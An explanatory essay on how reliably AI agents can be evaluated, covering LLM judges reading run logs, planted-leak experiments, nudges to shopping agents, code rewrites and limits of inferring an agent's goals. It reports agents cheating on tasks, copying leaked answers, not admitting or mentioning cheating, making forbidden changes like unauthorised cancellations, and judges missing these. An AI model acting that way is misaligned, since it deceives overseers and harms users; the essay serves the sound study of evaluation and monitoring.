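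The argument is convincing for copied answers and broken rules. It is less convincing for faulty tasks, because running the reference solution once can show that a task is faulty when a hundred logs of failed attempts do not. Kirgis and colleagues claim only that log analysis is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

By October 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). People can't read the logs of that many runs, so evaluators use language models to read them. These models are usually called judges or monitors.

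Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempts at cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading only a model's written reasoning is also unreliable, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the benchmark's own scoring on 2,160 customer requests that agents handled in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The benchmark compared the final database with the correct one, while the judge read the conversation and decided whether the agent had succeeded. When the judge evaluated the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs and disagreed on about 950.

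A consistent judge can look accurate when it isn't. A judge that passed every run, for example, would agree with itself 100% of the time. In a milder case, the Terminal-Bench audit's panel of judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested runs but matched the human labels on only 41.

To find out what the judges in the τ²-bench study missed, two people independently labelled 120 of the runs. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when the policy did not allow any change, for instance by cancelling a reservation that it should have refused to cancel. Im compared several ways of detecting these runs:

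| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Judge | 0 or 1 |
| Same judge, with the company's policy | 0 or 1 |
| Judge using the strongest model | 5 |
| Strongest judge, with the company's policy | 11, but it failed most correct runs too |
| Simple rule with no language model | 11 |

Eleven cases give only a rough limit, but if they are typical, we can say with 95% confidence that the first judge catches at most about 36% of forbidden changes. It probably misses so many because the conversations end politely. A customer who asks for a cancellation and gets it is satisfied, so the transcript looks like good service.

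The simple rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. Its perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because a forbidden change is by definition a change in a task that did not call for one. The rule also needs the benchmark's answer key, which a company serving real customers doesn't have. It would also pass an agent that refunded a customer double the amount owed, an error that Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs. Still, the result shows that evaluators shouldn't use a language model to look for something they can check directly in the database.

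When a judge disagrees with the benchmark, the judge may be right. An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025), used expert labels on 1,302 runs of web agents to assess 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rules. The labels covered success, side effects and needless repetition. According to Im, the fixed rules under-reported success, marking some good runs as failures. When a judge passes a run that the benchmark fails, someone has to look at the run to find out which is wrong.

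### When the reader makes mistakes

Evaluators can still learn a lot from an unreliable log reader. If it flags a run and a person finds the forbidden command in the log, the incident happened, even if the reader makes errors elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such deletions are rare and easy to verify, so evaluators can accept many false alarms to miss as few cases as possible.

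Estimating how often something happens is harder because it requires knowing the reader's error rates, as it did for the toxic chatbot responses. Im cites a study by Mohammadi (2026) in which judges found 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct. At that rate, confirmed flags on 9% of an agent's successful runs would suggest that about 20% of those runs had defects. For this reason, AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds.

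A judge's failure to find violations is only weak evidence that there are none. If its errors were independent, a judge that detects 45% of violations would have a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of missing all five in a set of five. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that overlooks one polite but forbidden cancellation will probably overlook the next. Even a long series of clean reports may therefore mean only that the judge keeps missing the same kind of violation.

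The share of runs that a reader flags is also a score, and two agents can get the same one while breaking a rule at different rates. Suppose one agent breaks the rule in 10% of its successful runs and the reader catches 90% of those cases, while another breaks it in 20% and the reader catches 45%. The reader flags 9% of each agent's successful runs. This could happen if the first agent explains each step and the second doesn't. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. To compare agents by the share of flagged runs, evaluators need to estimate the reader's accuracy separately for each agent, using runs that people have labelled.

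If an agent opened a page with the solution before submitting its work, an evaluator cannot tell from the log, however carefully they read it, whether the agent would have solved the task anyway. To find out, the evaluator has to remove the page and run the agent again.

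## Telling agents apart by changing the environment

While a leaked page is available, an agent that relies on it and an agent that could solve the task without it should both pass. Removing the page and running each agent again should tell them apart, because only the agent that relied on the page should then fail.

Two agents can act alike in every situation that one environment produces and still act differently in another. If M_e(π) is the pass rate of policy π in environment e, and

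M_e(π_A) = M_e(π_B),

the evaluator looks for an environment e′ in which

M_e′(π_A) ≠ M_e′(π_B).

To find an environment that tells agents apart, the evaluator writes down what each rival hypothesis predicts in each candidate environment and picks one where the predictions are far apart. The gap also determines how many runs the test needs. If one hypothesis predicts a pass rate of 70% and the other 30%, about 20 runs make the gap four standard errors wide. If the predictions are 70% and 60%, the same separation takes nearly 400 runs, and if both are 70%, no number of runs is enough.

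### Serial and parallel search

Psychologists faced this problem when they studied how people search their memory. A participant memorises a short list and then says whether a test item was on it. In 1966, Saul Sternberg found that response times rise linearly with the length of the list (Townsend, 1990, *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*). Sternberg concluded that people compare the test item with the memorised items one at a time (serial search) rather than all at once (parallel search).

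His data did rule out parallel searches in which the comparisons don't slow each other down. Such a search also takes longer with more items, because it has to wait for the slowest comparison, but its times follow a curve that flattens out. The data did not rule out parallel searches in which the comparisons compete for a limited capacity. Suppose that one comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average, that durations follow an exponential distribution, and that the search ends when every comparison has finished:

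| Items on the list | One at a time | All at once, no competition | All at once, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 73 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 83 ms | 160 ms |

In the last column, a comparison takes 40 ms on average when it runs alone, 53 ms alongside one other, 65 ms alongside two and 77 ms alongside three. These numbers are invented so that the averages match exactly. Townsend and others proved in the 1970s that wide classes of serial and parallel models can produce the same response times. So a rising line fits both kinds of search, but a flat line is, under certain conditions, strong evidence for parallel search. Townsend complains that many researchers kept treating the rising line as proof of serial search.

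A better experiment alters two things separately and then together. For a list of two items, it goes as follows:

1. Find one change that slows only the first comparison and another that slows only the second. Psychologists call this selective influence.
2. Measure the average response time with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.
3. Check that each change has an effect overall.
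4. Calculate the contrast T(both) − T(first only) − T(second only) + T(neither).

If each comparison takes exactly 100 ms normally and 150 ms when slowed, the results are:

| Kind of search | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel, waits for both comparisons | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

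In a serial search, the two delays add. In a parallel search that waits for both comparisons, the delays overlap, so the second adds nothing to the first. If the search stops as soon as one comparison finishes, the delays lengthen it only when both comparisons are delayed. With random durations, the size of the interaction between the delays changes but its sign stays the same in each case, as long as the parallel comparisons are independent.

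The independence assumption matters because, without it, a parallel search can produce the same times as the serial search: 200, 250, 250 and 300 ms. This happens if the parallel search has a fixed capacity and shifts all of it to the remaining comparison once the other finishes, since the total amount of work is the same. Townsend acknowledges that every method needs assumptions and recommends using more than one method.

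*Studying visual search using systems factorial methodology* (Fifić, Townsend and Eidels, 2008) reports that studies using this method have repeatedly found decisive evidence of parallel processing in visual search with small displays. For memory search, *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology* (Fific, Van Til and colleagues) describes an influential 2004 experiment in which some participants searched serially and others in parallel, so an average over all participants would describe neither group.

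The same design is useful for agents. Suppose an agent could copy an answer from either of two leaked files. Removing one file changes nothing because the other remains, so an evaluator who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If the agent needs both files, removing either one makes it fail. Only testing all four combinations of present and missing files separates an agent that needs at least one file, one that needs both and one that needs neither.

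### A correct leak and a false one

Removing a leaked page can also change the route that the agent takes through other pages, and then a drop in the score has two possible causes. Comparing runs that opened the page with runs that didn't is no better, because the questions with leaked answers may be easier or harder than the rest. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, avoid both problems by planting the leak themselves. Their benchmark, AcquaBench, gives an agent the same question under three conditions:

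- CLEAN contains only the information that the benchmark is supposed to provide.
- GOLD adds a source that states the correct answer.
- SHAM adds the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

The questions come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The main experiment uses 135 questions and four ways of reaching the sources: document search, a tool, a memory store and messages from another agent. Each model therefore has 540 results per condition:

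| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

GOLD minus CLEAN is the total effect of making the correct answer available. This difference alone doesn't show that the agent used the answer, because an extra source on the right topic might help in some other way. SHAM has the same source as GOLD with only the answer changed, so a positive GOLD minus SHAM difference means success depends on that answer being correct.

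The second contrast combines the benefit of a correct answer with the harm of a wrong one. For Llama, the 25.9 points consist of a rise of 18.0 from CLEAN to GOLD and a fall of 8.0 from CLEAN to SHAM (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). Some of that fall may come from the extra text rather than the wrong answer. A fourth condition, with a source of the same length that contains no answer, would help separate these effects.

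Both contrasts are averages, so they do not show whether the agent would have passed a particular run without the leak, but they do narrow the possibilities. On questions that a model failed under CLEAN, its pass rate was 32 to 39 points higher with the correct source than with the false one.

The planted answers also hid a difference between two agents. Qwen 32B beat Qwen 14B by 5.0 points under CLEAN but scored 0.6 points lower under GOLD (83.3% against 83.9%). The GOLD scores alone would suggest that the two are equally good at these questions. The size of the CLEAN gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 10.2 points.

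Luo and Peng then compared the experiment with a simple automatic log check, which looks for a single source containing both the words of the question and the words of the agent's answer. When one source revealed the answer, the check separated runs that depended on the leak from honest successes with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97. In a second version, they split the answer over two sources, one stating that a film was dedicated to a person with a code name and the other revealing who that person was. The AUC fell to 0.38 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen 32B, both worse than guessing, but GOLD still exceeded SHAM by 11.8 and 14.6 points. An experiment can thus detect reliance on a leak even if the evaluator doesn't know what the leak looks like in a log, though the evaluator has to be able to plant it.

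The experiment used small, older models on one benchmark, and the selection of questions favoured short answers. The size of the effect is weak evidence of how much leaks inflate the scores of current agents, which may find fewer leaks or use them better.

### What a shopping agent responds to

If an evaluation counts completed purchases, an agent that always buys the first product it sees can score as well as one that weighs price against quality. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used software that rewrites a shopping site's pages before the agent reads them. The agent has two products open in separate tabs and has to put the better one in the cart.

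The experiment uses 50 pairs of similar products and ten short messages, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each nudge appears on the first product, on the second or on neither, which gives 1,500 trials for each of 17 models. The researchers repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and then with those same pairs at equal prices. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised the chance that a model chose a product:

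| | Seen first | Higher rating | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product it saw. The other three models mostly chose the higher rating, and o3 and Llama 4 Maverick both seemed to pay little attention to nudges. A model that seems to do this may ignore nudges altogether, or it may follow them only when ratings and prices don't decide the choice. These two tendencies would produce similar choices among the original products but very different ones among products that are equal apart from the nudge. With ratings and prices equal, the effect of a nudge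 rose to 48.4 points for o3 but only to 9.7 for Maverick. The last two columns are the best evidence because they use the same pairs of products and differ only in whether the prices are equal.

When ratings were equal, Maverick preferred the cheaper product by 93.2 points. The product that had been cheaper lost this advantage once the researchers made the prices equal, so Maverick had responded to the price itself and not to some other quality that cheaper products tend to share.

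A large effect is not necessarily a mistake, since many buyers would want an agent to take the cheaper of two equally rated products. A choice that depends on which tab the agent opened first is harder to defend. Instructions can also change the response. In tests with six of the models, telling the agent that the user distrusts experts almost eliminated the effect of expert recommendations.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive to these features than people. Part of the difference may come from averaging. Thirty people made 50 choices each, and if some favour cheap products and others expensive ones, their preferences cancel out in the average. Each model's 1,500 choices in effect come from one shopper, so its preferences don't cancel out in this way.

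### Equal payoffs from opposite strategies

An earlier experiment in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) had models play a game that shows which information they look up. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes, knowing how many points each type of prize is worth but not how many of each type a basket contains. Before choosing, the player can spend points, usually 2, to reveal one of these hidden numbers. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and playing optimally earns about 184.

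GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always picked a basket without revealing anything and earned an estimated 146.5 points. GPT-4o Mini often revealed so much that it lost many points, and it earned 143.0. The 95% intervals overlap, so these payoffs hardly distinguish the two strategies. Removing the point deduction for revealing information should separate them. If neither model changed its strategy, GPT-4o Mini would keep the points it now loses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would earn no more than before.

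Half of the games also began with an offer of a default basket, the one that would be best if all prizes were worth the same. The offer made very different players look identical:

| Model | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 |
| o3-Mini | 158.89 | 179.54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 142.95 | 179.54 |

The identical payoffs suggest that all four models accepted the default every time. If every game had included a default, the models would have scored the same, even though they differ by almost 20 points when they have to search for themselves.

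### Noise in a robot's sensors

Robotics researchers used the same approach before language-model agents became common. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple walking controller that rivalled learned ones on the usual benchmarks but kept working when the sensors became noisy. The controller has only tens of adjustable numbers and moves each of the robot's motors in a rhythm generated by an oscillator. It uses no sensor readings, so the target positions of all the joints can be calculated before the robot moves, and sensor noise can't alter them. Noise can affect every decision of a controller that relies on sensor readings. The simple controller also worked on a real robot without special preparation, where the learned ones failed.

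The test is more informative when noise worsens a controller's performance than when it doesn't. A drop in performance shows that the controller uses its sensors, but a controller that performs well despite the noise may either ignore its sensors or be good at filtering out noise.

Some differences can be detected without changing the environment. Cherep and colleagues also cite work by Seyde and colleagues on controllers that can only turn motors fully on or fully off. These controllers matched the scores of ordinary controllers in simulation, but their abrupt movements can damage a physical robot. A record of the motor commands is enough to tell the two kinds of controller apart.

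### The same program, written differently

Researchers can test coding agents by rewriting a program without changing what it does. An agent that responds only to what the code does should succeed just as often on the rewritten version. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 14 kinds of change. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement or renaming a variable. Others add code that never runs, including decoys that contain keywords from the bug report and so turn up when the agent searches for those keywords.

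Each altered copy of a codebase received three randomly chosen kinds of change, which always affected the files that the agent would need to edit. The grading tests stayed the same. The researchers combined four models with two harnesses, the simple mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, and tested the resulting agents on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the newer SWE-bench Pro. For each task, every agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 altered copies.

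Running each copy only once is the best use of a fixed number of runs, because copies differ in difficulty, as tasks do, and only runs on new copies average out those differences. Repeated runs are useful when the evaluator wants to know how an agent does on one particular copy.

The changes lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by up to 6.7 percentage points. Six of the drops were statistically significant at the 95% level, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. So some of these agents respond to how code is written. There is no such evidence for individual tasks, where only 14 of 432 comparisons between an agent's original and altered runs were significant, no more than chance could produce.

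On SWE-bench Pro, the two harnesses had similar average scores on the original code, 76.4% for mini-SWE agent and 79.3% for OpenCode. The changes lowered mini-SWE agent's score by 1.9 points and OpenCode's by 3.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes also made successful runs between 4.0% and 22.9% more expensive in all eight combinations, an effect that success rates don't measure.

Agents responded to the changes in different ways. With mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 20% fewer steps on altered code but wrote more than twice as much per step. An evaluator who counted only steps would have thought the changes made its work easier.

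*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a related weakness in agents that look for security flaws. These agents find code changes taken from real repositories much harder to recognise and undo than mechanical rewrites.

### When the altered task is a different task

A change that doesn't affect a program's behaviour can still make it harder to read. A human programmer who searched for a keyword and found ten decoys would also lose time. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to such changes would mean that models rely on shallow patterns in the code rather than its meaning. The average drops in score can't establish this, because most of the altered copies combine several kinds of change. In one run they examined, decoys in the search results misled Opus, which looks more like a problem of finding the code than of understanding it. Testing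 renamed variables and decoys separately would help tell the two problems apart.

A change to the environment can also affect the grading. In a third version of AcquaBench, Luo and Peng replaced the leaked answer with another name for the same thing. Qwen 32B then scored 10.5 points lower with the correct source than without it. The correct answer probably didn't make the model worse at the questions. The model may have copied a name that the grader didn't accept. Luo and Peng treat the result as a limit of their measurement.

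Agents sometimes undo the change. In one run, the model MiniMax M2.5 found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before finishing its work. A pass in such a run is not evidence of how the agent copes with altered code. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys because agents often reset the code when there were too many. An agent that recognises an artificial change may also behave differently because it suspects a test.

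The format of a task can change what it measures. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A text description of the task tests whether a model understands the instructions, while showing it on a screen with a two-second deadline also tests perception and attention. In the benchmark, agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. When four of these were repeated without screenshots, scores fell by 31% to 53%. An agent that doesn't show a typical human pattern in such a test may lack the tendency, may have stopped too early for anyone to tell, or may never have received the information it needed. Before drawing conclusions from a missing effect, evaluators need to check that the change reached the agent and that the agent produced enough data.

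### How far a result carries

An effect found in one setting is often a poor guide to another. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the code lowered Qwen 3.6-27B's score by 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, and by 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. Opus lost 1.8 points in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, where three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the drop. Some of this variation is probably noise. With so few tasks, an average drop can have a standard error of around 2 points, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, no combination of model and harness showed a significant drop on both benchmarks, so an agent found robust on one codebase may not be robust on another.

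The shopping results have similar limits. Cherep and colleagues note that they tested choices between two products with text-only nudges, while real shoppers see pictures and choose from more products. Their figures show what those models responded to on those pages, so repeating the experiment on another site is a safer way to predict what an agent will do there.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. A page with ten features that can each be present or absent has 1,024 versions. Changing one feature at a time requires only 11 versions but misses effects that depend on combinations, such as a nudge that matters mainly when prices are equal. Evaluators therefore have to identify beforehand the combinations for which their hypotheses predict different behaviour.

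Even a well-designed experiment can distinguish agents only by the behaviour it tests. GOLD and SHAM show whether success depends on a supplied answer, but not whether the agent would obey an instruction not to look at that answer, because AcquaBench doesn't test such a ban. Two agents could respond identically to all three conditions even if one would obey the ban and the other would ignore it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to think of the ban, add it to the instructions and plant the answer where the agents can find it.

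## What full records of behaviour still leave open

Suppose evaluators planted every leak and added every rule they could think of, and ran the agent often enough to know the probability of each action in each situation the tests produced. They would know the agent's policy within those tests, but they might still not know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it expects its actions to do, or whether it acts the same way outside a test.

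These questions matter to an evaluator mainly because the answers help predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People change their habits when government policy changes, so a forecaster can't predict the effect of a new policy from habits alone, but has a better chance if they also know what people want.

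### Two goals, one behaviour

Researchers usually write a goal down as a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state of the environment. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the agent tries to maximise the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Working backwards from an agent's actions to its rewards goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning.

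Take a codebase with only two states, failing and working. The agent can repair failing code or leave it alone, and it can leave working code alone or break it. Each action always has its intended effect, and γ is 0.5. Compare two possible goals:

| Action | Working-code reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repair failing code | −1 | 1 |
| Leave failing code alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave working code alone | 2 | 0 |
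| Break working code | 0 | −4 |

The working-code reward pays for every step on which the code works and treats a repair as a cost. The repair reward pays for the repair and nothing for working code. Adding up the discounted rewards of some possible plans gives:

| Plan | Working-code reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start failing: repair, then leave alone | 1 | 1 |
| Start failing: never repair | 0 | 0 |
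| Start working: leave alone | 4 | 0 |
| Start working: break, repair, then leave alone | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Start working: break and never repair | 0 | −4 |

Plans that start with failing code have the same total reward under both goals, and plans that start with working code all total exactly 4 less under the repair reward. For each starting state, the plans therefore rank in the same order under both goals, and an agent with either goal repairs failing code and then leaves it alone. The two agents could not be distinguished by any number of runs in this environment.

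The example follows a general recipe. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The repair reward comes from the working-code reward with a potential of 0 for failing code and 4 for working code. Over a whole run the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

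because each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the run starts, so the best plan stays the best. The −4 for breaking working code is part of this balance. Without it, an agent with the repair reward would profit from breaking the code in order to repair it again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such terms or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the best policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward may alter the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

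In a single known environment, even more goals fit the agent's behaviour. An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much, and a reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible for many kinds of data. They also point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward gives the same answer to the question being asked. Someone predicting only what the agent will do in the same codebase doesn't need to know which of the two goals the agent has.

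### Patience and preference

Economists have the same difficulty with people. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, study models of choices with long-term consequences, such as education, retirement or having children. The data show how often people in each situation choose each option, and economists want to infer how much each option is worth to them. Magnac and Thesmar prove that the data fit exactly one set of values once the researcher has fixed three things:

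- the discount factor
- the distribution of people's unobserved tastes
- the current and future value of one reference option.

If the researcher makes different assumptions, other values fit the same data equally well. When the researcher fixes only the discount factor and the distribution of tastes, the choices still determine how choosing a given option now and the reference option next time compares with choosing the reference option both times.

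In an extreme case, which Magnac and Thesmar credit to Manski, any far-sighted decision-maker behaves exactly like some decision-maker who ignores the future. In the codebase example, an agent that counts only its immediate reward would act just like the far-sighted agent with the working-code reward if it received 1 for repairing failing code, 0.5 for leaving failing code alone, 4 for leaving working code alone and 0.5 for breaking it. The two would act alike because these numbers include everything the far-sighted agent expects to gain later.

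Researchers therefore usually choose their own value for the discount factor, which measures people's patience, as Abbring and Daljord (2020) report. Koopmans could determine a demand curve by assuming that rain has no direct effect on demand, but a similar assumption does not in general determine a single discount factor, although the data may contradict the assumption.

### What a second environment adds

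Moving the agent to another environment can distinguish the two goals. Suppose the files become read-only, so attempts at repair do nothing. An agent with the working-code reward stops trying, because each attempt now only lowers its reward by 1. An agent with the repair reward keeps trying, because each attempt earns it 1.

Changing how far ahead the agent has to plan can also help tell the two rewards apart. If the harness ended each run after one action, an agent with the working-code reward would not repair failing code, because it would lose reward by making the repair and the run would end before it gained any from the working code. An agent with the repair reward would still make the repair.

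Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about agents that choose partly at random. Such an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward it can expect after taking that action and λ sets how random its choices are. The probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another, which an agent that always picks the best action never shows. Even so, in a single environment the rewards that fit the agent's policy π are all those of the form

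f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′, the sum runs over all s′, and v can assign any number to each state.

Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. The codebase has two states with two actions each, so there are four rewards to find. The probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to 1, so the evaluator learns one independent number per state, or two in all. That leaves two numbers free, the values of v for failing and working code.

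Cao and colleagues prove that if the evaluator also observes the policy for the same reward in a second environment, with different transitions or a different discount factor, the two policies together determine the reward up to an additive constant, as long as the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of potentials: the reward remains ambiguous if some combination of potentials could disguise it in both environments at once. In the two-state codebase, no such disguise exists when repairs stop working in the second environment, or when only γ changes, say from 0.5 to 0.2. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two environments and for three.

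The theorem requires the evaluator to already know several things, including λ, the discount factors and how both environments respond to every action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined what happens when the discount factors are unknown. In a toy environment with two demonstrators, every combination of discount factors had its own reward that reproduced their behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. Even when the reward can be identified in principle, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are nearly alike.

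Skalse and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about new environments. They let the reward depend on the state an action leads to as well as on the action. In the original codebase, repairs always succeed, so any reward for a failed repair fits the record. Once the files are read-only, that reward determines whether the agent keeps trying. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour can give that action any expected value in the new one.

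The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues assume that an action earns the same reward whatever it leads to. That assumption looks doubtful for agents whose developers reward them when tests pass, since the same edit earns different rewards depending on whether the tests pass. Skalse and colleagues agree that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Evaluators who use such data for prediction should make sure that the outcomes that matter, such as a failed repair, occur in at least one of the environments.

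### If the agent may be irrational

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent pursues its goal competently, perhaps with some randomness. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about an AI system that tries to learn what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It splits an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skills and biases.

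If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line: assume a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. An agent that repairs failing code and leaves working code alone could be any of these:

- a competent agent with the working-code reward
- an agent with no goal that simply follows this rule
- an agent that looks only one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does
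- an agent whose rewards are the working-code rewards with the signs reversed and which always chooses the worst plan for its own goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. Each explanation combines a reward, which is what the agent wants, with a planner, which turns that reward into actions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Explaining the agent as having no goal takes little more than a description of its behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Explanations that match our judgement of what people want and where they are biased are likely to be longer. Program length depends on the programming language, so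 the argument holds only for what they call reasonable languages, and they describe part of it as semi-formal.

More environments may not settle the matter either. The competent agent and its reversed counterpart act alike in every environment, however many one tries.

An evaluator who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to choose between two explanations that make the same predictions everywhere. The choice matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, because a mistake can then lead to a large loss. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy one follows, there is a possible reward under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The agent with no goal is more of a problem for prediction, because a rule about repairing code in one environment doesn't determine what the agent will do in another.

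Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that behaviour alone can't justify. Evaluators of AI agents have some basis for such assumptions, because developers know what they rewarded during training and can check whether the agent became good at earning that reward. If it did, a competent agent is more plausible than one that systematically defeats itself, but this evidence comes from training and isn't in the evaluation record.

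### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even an agent whose goal we know can be unpredictable if we don't know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind ask what an evaluator can conclude about such an agent in a new environment. They assume the agent has a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and chooses whatever this model predicts will work best. They also assume the agent is grounded, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where evaluators observed it.

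Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Two of the types have high blood pressure:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Not high | No | Yes |
| 3 | Not high | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
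| 5 | Not high | No | No |

Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Now suppose that it has to treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high level. Two world models agree with every row of the table above but disagree about these patients:

| Patient type | Model 1: treatment 0 | Model 1: treatment 1 | Model 2: treatment 0 | Model 2: treatment 1 |
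|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model 1 continues to prescribe treatment 1, while an AI with model 2 switches to treatment 0. Their earlier records would be identical, including every prescription and result.

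The models match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high to begin with. They can differ on types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has ever seen those patients with high blood pressure. These patients, 60% of the total, correspond to the unread runs in Manski's bounds. Treatment 1 works for at least 40% of all patients, and for 100% if it works for every unknown case. Treatment 0 works for between 20% and 80%. The advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 40 − 80 = −40 points to 100 − 20 = 80 points.

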